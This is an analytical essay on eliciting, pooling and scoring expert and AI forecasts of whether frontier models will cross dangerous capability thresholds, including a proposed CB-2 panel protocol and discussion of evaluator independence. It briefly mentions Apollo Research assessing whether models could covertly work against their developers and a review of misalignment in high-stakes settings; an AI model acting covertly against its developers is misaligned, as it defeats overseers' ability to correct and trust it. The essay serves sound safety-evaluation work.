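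Roger Cooke's classical model, from 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the facilitator already knows. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the questions of interest and for perhaps twenty seed questions. If the expert is well calibrated, about one of the twenty true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

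Experts' weights can differ greatly. Suppose expert A's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, and expert B's are 4, 6, 6 and 4. A's calibration score is 0.62 and B's is 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, A gets about a hundred times B's weight, although A's ranges contained 16 of the 20 answers and B's contained 12.

Researchers have argued for years about whether weighting experts by their performance on seed questions beats a simple average. Performance weights look much better when scored on the same seed questions used to set them, but this is weak evidence. In 2008, Clemen scored them on seed questions held back from the weighting and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Colson and Cooke repeated this test in 2017 with 33 newer studies. Performance weights did better in most of them, though by less than when scored on the questions used to set them.

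The evidence therefore leans towards weighting experts by performance where good seed questions exist. An AI developer could write some using its many unpublished test results, for example by asking the panel to predict how last month's internal model scored. But people who predict scores well may still misjudge what a terrorist could do with the model, and twenty extra questions would add a lot of work for busy experts such as virologists.

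### SaferAI's studies of cyber misuse

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried these methods on AI-assisted hacking. For the pilot study, Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts to a two-hour online workshop, and seven answered every question. The researchers told the experts that a cybercrime group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. For each of five increasingly difficult tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the experts then estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

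The researchers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and the groups reasoned differently about the fourth task. Three experts in Group A began at 40%, 55% and 60%, and moved to 55%, 60% and 60% after discussion. An expert in Group B began at 35%. Group A concluded that many criminal groups are technically weak, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. Group B concluded that real malware work is messier than hacking exercises, so the model would help only a little. A facilitator who met only Group A would have reported a near-consensus just below 60%.

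The workshop format caught some mistakes but missed others. On the easiest task, one expert lowered an estimate from 75% to 30%. But the researchers learned only afterwards that two experts had misread the question, and excluded their answers. Participants also wanted to know how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or just once. Some had answered on different assumptions. Policy thresholds with words like "significantly help" leave at least as much room for misreading as this one-sentence question about malware.

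In a later, larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios and used the IDEA protocol for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. They approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a workshop. A process like this takes weeks or months, which is a serious drawback when developers release new models every few months.

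The experts disagreed more as the assumed AI became more capable. This is a problem for estimating the probability of crossing a threshold, because the estimate usually concerns a model stronger than any the experts have used. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

Their calculation took all the inputs for each simulated run from a single expert, an approach worth copying. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step a 10% chance of success while another gives each 90%. Their probabilities for the whole attack are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Averaging each step first gives 50% for each, and 25% for the attack. The second result is lower because it also includes combinations of one expert's estimate for the first step with the other's for the second, which neither expert believes.

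### Combining five answers

Suppose five evaluators estimate the probability of a crossing at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The mean is 25% and the median is 20%. A third common rule converts each probability to odds, takes their geometric mean and converts the result back. The odds are 1/19, 1/9, 1/4, 3/7 and 3/2. Their product is 1/1,064, and its fifth root is 0.248, which corresponds to a probability of about 20%.

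The median and the geometric mean agree here by coincidence, as small changes to the answers show.

| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Lowest falls from 5% to 0.1% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Highest rises from 60% to 95% | 32% | 20% | 29% |

The mean is the right answer if one of the five estimates is correct and nobody knows which. It also suits a developer that mainly fears missing a crossing, because one high estimate raises the mean even when the other four are low. Here, the evaluator who said 60% contributes 12 of the mean's 25 percentage points.

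The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when every evaluator is well calibrated. It also gives the same result whether the answers are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if a model has crossed the threshold as if it has not. For the five answers, the geometric mean gives 43% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 44% if we update first and 50% if we pool first. But one overconfident evaluator can halve the geometric mean, as the table shows, and one who answers 0% makes it zero.

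Taking the median protects against misread questions and typing errors, but the most worried evaluator could raise their estimate from 60% to 95% without changing the result.

The way expert judgements are gathered and combined can greatly affect the resulting estimate. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each used experts to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their medians were fairly similar, but their means were far apart, partly because one expert's high estimates dominated Livermore's mean. A committee that investigated the difference concluded in 1997 that it came largely from how the two organizations had handled their experts, and wrote guidelines for later studies.

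No pooling rule can combine evidence that the experts have not shared. Suppose five evaluators all start at 10%, and each sees a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 20%. All three rules give 20%, but someone who had seen all five pieces would estimate about 86%. This is the best argument for letting experts talk before the facilitator combines their answers. In practice, a panel reads mostly the same test results, so the right answer would be much closer to 20%.

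A developer that publishes only a combined estimate of 25% hides whether the evaluators agreed. If five evaluators gave answers from 5% to 60%, they evidently disagree about something, whereas five answers of 25% would leave no obvious dispute to investigate. If one experiment could settle the disagreement, it is probably worth funding, because the result might move the estimate close to either end of the range.

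### The record on AI capabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs LEAP, a monthly survey about the future of AI, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments only after 2030. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article on Wish Pittsburgh. By April 2025, FRI and its partner SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match such a team on the test.

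The same experts' conditional forecasts were more useful. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. When o3 matched them, readers already had the experts' estimate of the resulting risk, even though the experts had badly misjudged when this would happen.

Pairs of answers like these also imply a limit on how likely the expert thinks the capability is to arrive in time. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability can't consistently give the capability more than a 20% chance of arriving in time, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3%. A facilitator can point this out so that the expert can reconsider one of the numbers.

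FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts from an earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
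| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are related, so they are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent surprises would be. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known outcomes, which also covered energy and weapons. Forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about all technology. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the current trend.

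LEAP's short-term forecasts of AI have often been too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although on only 15 problems.

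In April 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implied one doubling about every seven months, slightly slower than METR's long-run trend. Extending the faster trend since 2023 would have given nearly six hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

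Todd (2026), a member of the panel, explains in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* why Todd's own forecasts were too low. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

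Raising every forecast because of this record would have made predictions worse on the question closest to CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training make biological weapons. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. For the internet-only group, the median forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%.

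Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group, compared with 16% for superforecasters. The samples were small, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to fill a panel with virologists just because the threshold concerns viruses. Experts have tended to underestimate how well models will score on tests and, in this trial at least, to overestimate how much models help beginners in a laboratory. A panel forecasting CB-1 should see both results before it starts, because the threshold is about what people can do with the model.

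Lifland and colleagues showed in November 2026 how much even full-time forecasters can change their estimates in response to one piece of evidence. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put a 50% chance on a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, all of the forecasters thought the milestone was likely to arrive in 2027. Their calculations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they published each method separately, so readers can see how the date depends on the method. But they work together and relied heavily on the same METR report, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among forecasters who had worked independently.

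### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an insignificant 0.26 points per question in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, and beat a team of all 274 bots by 12.08. Adding weaker forecasters made the pooled answer much worse, which supports choosing forecasters by their record.

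AI systems' forecasting skill may not carry over to capability thresholds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a test FRI ran about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Both AI and human forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Most useful questions about a threshold are conditional questions about AI progress, so both weaknesses apply.

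Researchers also use language models to simulate a panel of experts. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different personas and asked each for the estimates they sought from human experts. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human ones, but were often more conservative about quantities and more certain of their answers, especially for highly capable AI. Five personas of one model share its knowledge and blind spots, so they shouldn't count as five experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants were encouraged by simulated estimates that correlate strongly with human ones. But a simulation that agrees closely with human experts will repeat their mistakes, including low forecasts of AI progress.

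An AI forecaster's number also depends on the exact wording of the question. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will formally declare that a model has crossed a higher-tier threshold, or activate equivalent safeguards, before 21 May 2027. Anthropic's November filing does not count, because it names no model. The question would most likely resolve "yes" through an announcement of new safeguards, perhaps in the Risk Report due around February. The 78% is therefore largely a forecast of what Anthropic will announce, rather than the probability of a dangerous new capability.

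### A protocol for CB-2

CB-2 is the threshold at which a model could replace world-leading weapons specialists. It is a good candidate for a formal procedure because Anthropic still judges its models to be below it, but that judgement has become less clear. Suppose Anthropic wants a forecast in January 2027 and plans its next full round of tests for the end of June.

The company recruits twelve people: four biologists or chemists, four specialists in testing AI models and four forecasters with good records. Most of them work outside the company, to limit conflicts of interest. At the acceptance rate in SaferAI's larger study, the company would have to approach nearly 60 people to fill twelve places, so it should pay the panel and keep it together for later rounds. An independent facilitator divides the panel into two mixed groups that do not talk to each other until the end.

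The panel signs confidentiality agreements and receives a file of about thirty pages. It contains the test results at several computing budgets, examples of failed attempts, and the expert testers' ratings and disagreements. It also includes the company's plans and predicted scores for its next model. The facilitator adds a page on how past forecasts of test scores and laboratory work turned out. The facilitator also adds a simple extension of the current trend, because panels have struggled to forecast more accurately than such extensions.

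Each expert answers five questions:

1. Suppose a judging panel named today had Mythos 5.2 without safeguards, three months and $1 million of computing. What is the probability that it would find that the model meets the CB-2 definition in version 3.4 of the policy?
2. What is the probability that Anthropic finishes training a stronger model by 30 June 2027, whether or not it releases it?
3. If Mythos 5.2 does not meet the definition and Anthropic finishes a stronger model by then, what is the probability that the new model meets it under the same conditions?
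4. If Mythos 5.2 does not meet the definition and Anthropic finishes no stronger model, what is the probability that better tools or prompting bring Mythos 5.2 up to the definition by then?
5. What is the probability that at least one Anthropic model, released or not, meets the definition by 30 June 2027?

These questions are about the event itself, but one LEAP question was about the panel's future opinion of it. FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25%. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably misread the question and recommends asking for the probability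 directly. FRI corrected the wording of its report and of its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, but maintained that the error did not affect its main findings.

The fifth question is a check on the other four. An expert who answers 10%, 90%, 30% and 5% to the first four implies a total probability of 0.10 + 0.90 × (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.05), or about 35%. If the same expert answers 20% to the fifth, the facilitator shows them both figures and asks which answer they want to change. Experts also give the lowest and highest plausible values for each probability, with a sentence on what would have to be true for each value to be right. These sentences are probably more useful than the values because they point to the evidence that would change an expert's mind.

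The exercise takes about two weeks. The experts spend the first week reading and answering privately. Each group then meets for two hours to compare interpretations and evidence, without trying to agree, and the experts answer again alone. The facilitator shows each group the other's answers only after this second round. If the two medians are far apart, the groups meet together and everyone answers a third time. When the next model finishes pretraining and the company knows its loss, the panel answers the third question again, which should take an hour.

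The facilitator calculates each expert's total before combining the totals, and uses the median as the main figure because misreadings are common. The company must agree to this rule before the first round so that it can't pick whichever average is lowest. Two or three AI forecasters, preferably from other companies, work from a copy of the file with the hazardous details removed. Their answers are kept separate from the human median until the AI forecasters have a better record on similar questions.

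Anthropic then publishes the five questions, the median, the mean and every expert's first and final answers without names. It labels each answer with the expert's field and whether they work at the company, because the gap between staff and outsiders may matter as much as the combined estimate. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly shows its author's range next to those of six subject experts and five superforecasters. Anthropic also publishes how many people it approached, the main reasons for the highest and lowest estimates, and the kinds of evidence the panel saw that can't be made public.

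## How can the forecasts be checked and kept honest?

After the June deadline in the CB-2 example, the facilitator can compare each expert's forecast with what happened. A scoring rule turns that comparison into a number. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) treats the number as a penalty, so lower is better. A rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a higher expected penalty.

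The Brier score is the simplest strictly proper rule for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast scores (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, if a model crosses the threshold, and 0.3², or 0.09, if none does. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose an expert believes the probability is p but reports q. The expected penalty is

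p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The expert's report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. An expert who believes the probability is 30% and reports 30% expects a penalty of 0.21. Reporting 10% or 50% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.25.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a rule that pays forecasters the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred. An expert who believes an event has a 30% chance would expect to receive 0.58 for reporting 30% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) and 0.70 for reporting 0%. If a developer paid its evaluators this way, they would soon go back to giving yes-or-no verdicts, in the form of 0% or 100% forecasts.

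The Brier score penalises errors in small probabilities only lightly. Reporting 1% when the true probability is 5% adds 0.0016 to the expected penalty, the same as reporting 46% when it is 50%, although a developer might prepare very differently for a 1-in-100 risk and a 1-in-20 risk. The logarithmic score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) also lists as strictly proper, separates 1% from 5% more clearly. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If a model crosses the threshold, a forecaster who answered 5% gets a penalty of 3.0 and one who answered 1% gets 4.6. An answer of 0% gets an infinite penalty, so the organisers would need to set a minimum probability.

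### When the forecast changes the outcome

These results assume that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. The assumption often fails for capability thresholds, because developers ask for forecasts in order to act on them.

Suppose a developer runs extra elicitation whenever the forecast is 30% or more. Evaluators have a 50% chance of finding a crossing with the extra work and a 20% chance with ordinary tests. Forecasts of 50% and 20% would therefore each be accurate once the developer had acted on them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point. The expected Brier penalty is 0.25 at 50% and 0.16 at 20%, so a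 forecaster who wants a good score will answer 20%, and the developer will skip the tests most likely to reveal a crossing.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise found that proper rules can give experts a reason to manipulate events through their forecasts, and constructed a class of rules that avoids this within its model. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has bounded influence, some rule brings the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. No rule can do this for questions with more than two outcomes, such as which quarter a crossing will happen in. Their result doesn't solve the elicitation example, where both answers are already fixed points.

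Conditional forecasts help more. The expert gives one probability for ordinary tests and another for extra tests, and the organisers score only the one that matches what the developer did. The developer sees both probabilities, such as 20% and 50%, before it decides. An expert could still try to steer the decision towards the option that is easier to predict, so the expert should not know exactly how the developer will choose. Forecasts that can trigger a pause in development are open to the same manipulation, with much more at stake.

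### Six forecasts a year

A developer with three thresholds and two full rounds of tests a year makes six forecasts a year. Suppose the true probability of a crossing is 30% each time, and its forecasters always answer 30%. The share of a year's forecasts that end in a crossing will still vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 6), or about 19 percentage points. With 100 forecasts the standard error falls to 4.6 points, but making that many would take almost 17 years.

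Suppose a developer makes six forecasts a year, and each has an independent 30% chance of being followed by a crossing. A forecaster who always answers 10% will get a better Brier score than one who correctly answers 30% in any year with no crossings or only one, which happens 42% of the time. The developer would need about 84 forecasts before the expected gap between the two forecasters' scores reached two standard errors.

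Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the forecasts as independent, when one strong model could cross two thresholds at once. A threshold also drops out of the series once a model has crossed it, so three thresholds can produce at most three crossings. Pooling forecasts from five developers would give up to 30 a year, but the developers' definitions differ, and an unexpected speed-up across the industry would make all the forecasts wrong at the same time.

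Evaluators can build a longer record by also forecasting many intermediate test scores. If a developer trains five models in a year and runs twenty tests on each, its forecasters can make 100 predictions. For each test, they can assign probabilities across the full range of possible scores, and the organisers can apply the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier penalties over every possible cut-off. If the actual score is 0.76, a forecaster who expected 0.75 does better than one who expected 0.50, even if both correctly predicted a score below 0.80.

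A hundred predictions of this kind contain less information than a hundred independent ones. A model that is stronger than expected will usually beat the forecast on most of its tests, so adding models is more useful than adding tests. If the errors on one model's twenty tests have a correlation of 0.3, the twenty forecasts contain about as much information as three independent ones, since 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) is 3.0. Five models then provide the equivalent of about 15 independent forecasts, which gives a standard error of 12 points for a true rate of 30%.

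Forecasters' skill at predicting test scores may also not carry over to predicting whether a model will cross a threshold. In virology, forecasters underestimated AI's test results but overestimated how much it would help novices. Evaluators can reduce the problem by including questions closer to the threshold, such as how expert testers will rate the next model's help or how novices will do in a trial. There will be only a few such questions, because each takes weeks of skilled people's time. A good record on test scores is therefore only modest evidence that a forecaster can predict threshold crossings, though a poor record is still a good reason to drop them.

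### Deciding whether a crossing happened

Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to resolve it by applying rules set in advance to decide whether the event happened. This can be hard. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, had been waiting for an ASL-3 model since 2023, but they couldn't agree on whether Opus 4 was one.

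One market, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, had a deadline at the end of 2025. Its creator required public messaging that asserted this "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". After the announcement, the creator planned to resolve the market as yes the next morning unless someone objected. A trader then quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. The creator thought this looked like significant hedging and decided to wait for a final determination. The market stayed open, and its price was 89% at one point. By then the price mainly reflected what Anthropic might say and how the creator might interpret it, so traders could learn little from it about what Opus 4 could do.

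*The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* was a market on whether that system would qualify because of misuse or autonomy. It required a "clear public disclosure" that Anthropic had found that a model qualified, and its creator thought the announcement did not yet count. Earlier that month, the creator had to add a rule because Anthropic had reorganised the categories the question depended on.

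A third market did resolve. Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* had a six-month wait after the first disclosure, in case an older model turned out to qualify. The creator provisionally accepted the May announcement, and would have reversed this if Anthropic had decided within six months that the model was only ASL-2. The market resolved on time, on 24 November, because the creator had set a default in case Anthropic never settled the matter.

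That case is likely to be common, because once a developer has put the safeguards in place, finding out whether the model needed them costs money and changes little. A public record based on developers' own declarations would then contain many forecasts that nobody can score.

Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic listed two updates in its August Risk Report alone, so organisers have to keep using the definition that applied when the forecasters answered. FutureSearch warns that its own question about Anthropic's next tier might not resolve as yes even if a model crosses into it, because Anthropic could rename its tiers or describe new safeguards as ordinary policy updates.

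Under Anthropic's declaration of November 2026, the question "Has Anthropic met its automated-research threshold?" would have resolved as yes, but "Has Mythos 5.2 met it?" would have resolved as no. The yes is not entirely certain because, as Zinner points out, Anthropic wrote in the same filing that it continues to assess the underlying data.

A forecasting question can avoid most of these problems if its organisers copy the full definition into it and appoint a panel to decide by a fixed date, whatever the developer has declared. The panel should judge the model without its safeguards, so that precautions don't affect the answer. If seven of ten panellists find a crossing, the organisers can resolve the question at 70% and give each forecaster 0.7 times the penalty for a yes plus 0.3 times the penalty for a no. Forecasters then do best by reporting the share of the panel they expect to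 find a crossing. The panel should also review its decision a year later, because missed crossings often come to light only when someone finds better prompts or tools.

Organisers should be reluctant to cancel questions. The misuse-or-autonomy market's rules called for cancelling it if Anthropic adopted a policy that prevented disclosure. This is fair to people who have placed bets, but a developer has most reason to become secretive when its models are close to a threshold. Cancelling questions when that happens would remove many of the most likely crossings from the record and make forecasters who gave low probabilities look more accurate than they were.

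### Reasons to report the wrong number

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only for forecasters who care about nothing except their score. Suppose a developer pays each forecaster $10,000, minus $10,000 times the Brier score. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) cites the standard result that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper when rescaled in this way. But a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% and reports 20% loses only $100 on average. If each ten-point reduction is worth $200 to the forecaster, because of shares in the company or an easier relationship with a manager, the most profitable report is 20%. Multiplying the payments by ten would shrink the distortion from ten percentage points to one, but the developer would pay each forecaster up to $100,000 per question.

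Developers bear most of the consequences of a high estimate, which can include expensive safeguards, a later launch and awkward questions from regulators. In August, Anthropic's public account of its research acceleration sounded more reassuring than its private one, as one would expect from its incentives, although the company thought its private estimate leaned high. The incentives changed when the company prepared to sell shares, since investors can sue over serious risks that a company leaves out of its prospectus. This may help explain why Anthropic declared the threshold met in a securities filing. FutureSearch thinks liability could instead make a public company's managers more cautious about formal declarations.

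Employees may give low estimates because they own shares, or because they don't want to delay a colleague's project. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure, but only if the panel is large enough that a manager can't guess who gave a high estimate. In a company with three virologists, labelling answers by field could reveal who gave them.

Some forecasters have the opposite motive, and one who believes the probability is 30% might report 50% to make sure that the developer acts. This worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.04 and may feel responsible. But if the developer has already chosen a low trigger to be cautious, the exaggeration counts the same caution twice. Once managers suspect exaggeration, they will discount every high forecast, including the honest ones. A developer that wants a margin of safety should put it in the rule for acting on the forecast, not in the probability.

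### Outside evaluators

People outside the company have less to lose from a high estimate, but they usually need the company's permission to see the evidence. METR, for example, is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses the conflicts it can't remove. It would not lose a fee after an unwelcome finding, but it could lose the model access and free tokens that AI companies have given it, which it uses for research as well as evaluations.

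Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out any who hold equity in the company they assess. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. For example, METR's first assessment there covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz also thinks that the work of one of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, looks a lot like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. He cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

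METR judged that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by July. This is the best evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still publish a finding the company would not welcome. But it is only one case, and readers cannot tell whether an evaluator softened a judgement before publishing it.

The terms of publication matter as much as access, and they vary a good deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms than the team that studied acceleration had. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four partners, has six people working at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers.

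| Review | Main evidence | Company's power over the text | What readers learn about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, at Anthropic (October 2026) | Internal Risk Report only | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR, at Anthropic (November 2026) | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
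| Apollo, at OpenAI (from November 2026) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

Anthropic didn't use its veto over Jurkovic and colleagues' review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even a rarely used veto distorts the record, because the public sees only the reviews the company didn't block. If a company blocked one critical review in five, the other four reviewers could all truthfully state that nothing had been removed from their reviews.

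A right to disclose redactions avoids this problem and lets readers tell a nearly complete report from a heavily cut one. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. In November it stated that Anthropic had redacted most of its most informative evidence on acceleration. Only because METR could disclose this do readers know to trust their own reading of the first report more than their reading of the second.

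But disclosure doesn't replace the missing evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement on hard scientific questions. When evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can also work out which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra thinks companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. A crossing probability with firm resolution rules would be more precise, but outsiders would still need the evidence to judge a single forecast before its deadline.

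Apollo's terms would make it hard to publish forecasts collected from staff. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, and nobody can independently establish that a researcher privately puts the probability at 40%. If OpenAI refuses to confirm such information, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An agreement on forecasting could go further and bar the company from redacting any final probability.

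### Sealed forecasts

A developer may have good reasons to keep a forecast private for a while. Predicted scores for an unreleased model, which Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, could help competitors, but they lose most of their commercial value once the model is out. The developer can still commit to a forecast by putting it in a file with a long random string, running the file through a hash function, which converts it into a short code, and publishing the code. When the developer later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the forecast hasn't changed. Without the random string, an outsider could discover the forecast before its release by trying all 101 whole-number percentages.

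A dishonest developer could seal five different forecasts and open only the most accurate. To prevent this, developers should publish the questions, the number of sealed files and the opening date when they seal the forecasts, or leave a copy of the forecasts with an outside evaluator. They also need to publish the resolution rules, or nobody can score the forecasts once they are opened, as happened with Anthropic's 2024 forecasts for Claude 3 Opus.

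Sealing a forecast preserves the record, but people outside the developer can't see the forecast until it is opened. If a developer seals a 60% forecast in January and opens it in July, other companies and the public lose six months they could have used to prepare. A regulator would need to see the number in January.

### Scoring without a known outcome

It may never be clear whether some models crossed a threshold. For such cases, researchers have developed peer prediction, which scores each person's report against other people's reports. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* applies it to reviews of scientific papers, whose true quality nobody observes. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) applies it to probability forecasts. Both papers build on strictly proper scoring rules.

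In a simplified example, expert A believes there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. The organisers score A's forecast against a yes-or-no judgement by expert B, who is right 80% of the time whether or not the model has crossed. A should expect B to say yes with a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%, so a plain Brier score would reward A for reporting 38% instead of 30%. If the organisers know B's error rate, they can correct for it by calculating (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), which gives 30%.

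For a capability threshold, nobody knows B's error rate, because measuring it directly would require past cases where we know whether the model crossed the threshold. Organisers could estimate it from how often many experts agree across many questions, but only by assuming that the experts' mistakes are mostly independent. Members of a threshold panel read the same file and often share assumptions. If they all underestimate AI progress by the same amount, they will predict one another very well and get excellent scores. They could also score well by agreeing on an answer in advance.

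Peer prediction is better at finding a careless panellist than at testing the panel as a whole. Organisers who use it should include some questions that will have definite answers within a few months, such as the next model's test scores, and check whether the experts who agree most with their peers predict those answers better. If they don't, the organisers should give the peer scores little weight.

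## What should a given probability trigger?

Anthropic forecast that Claude 3 Opus had a 30%, 30% and 5% chance of reaching three sets of warning scores. When Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) appeared on a public forum that May, a reader asked for the lowest percentage that the company would treat as if the model had already reached a score. Under the policy, evaluators were to test with close to their best elicitation, so the reader thought it reasonable to count some expected improvement in advance, giving less weight to improvement that was further off.

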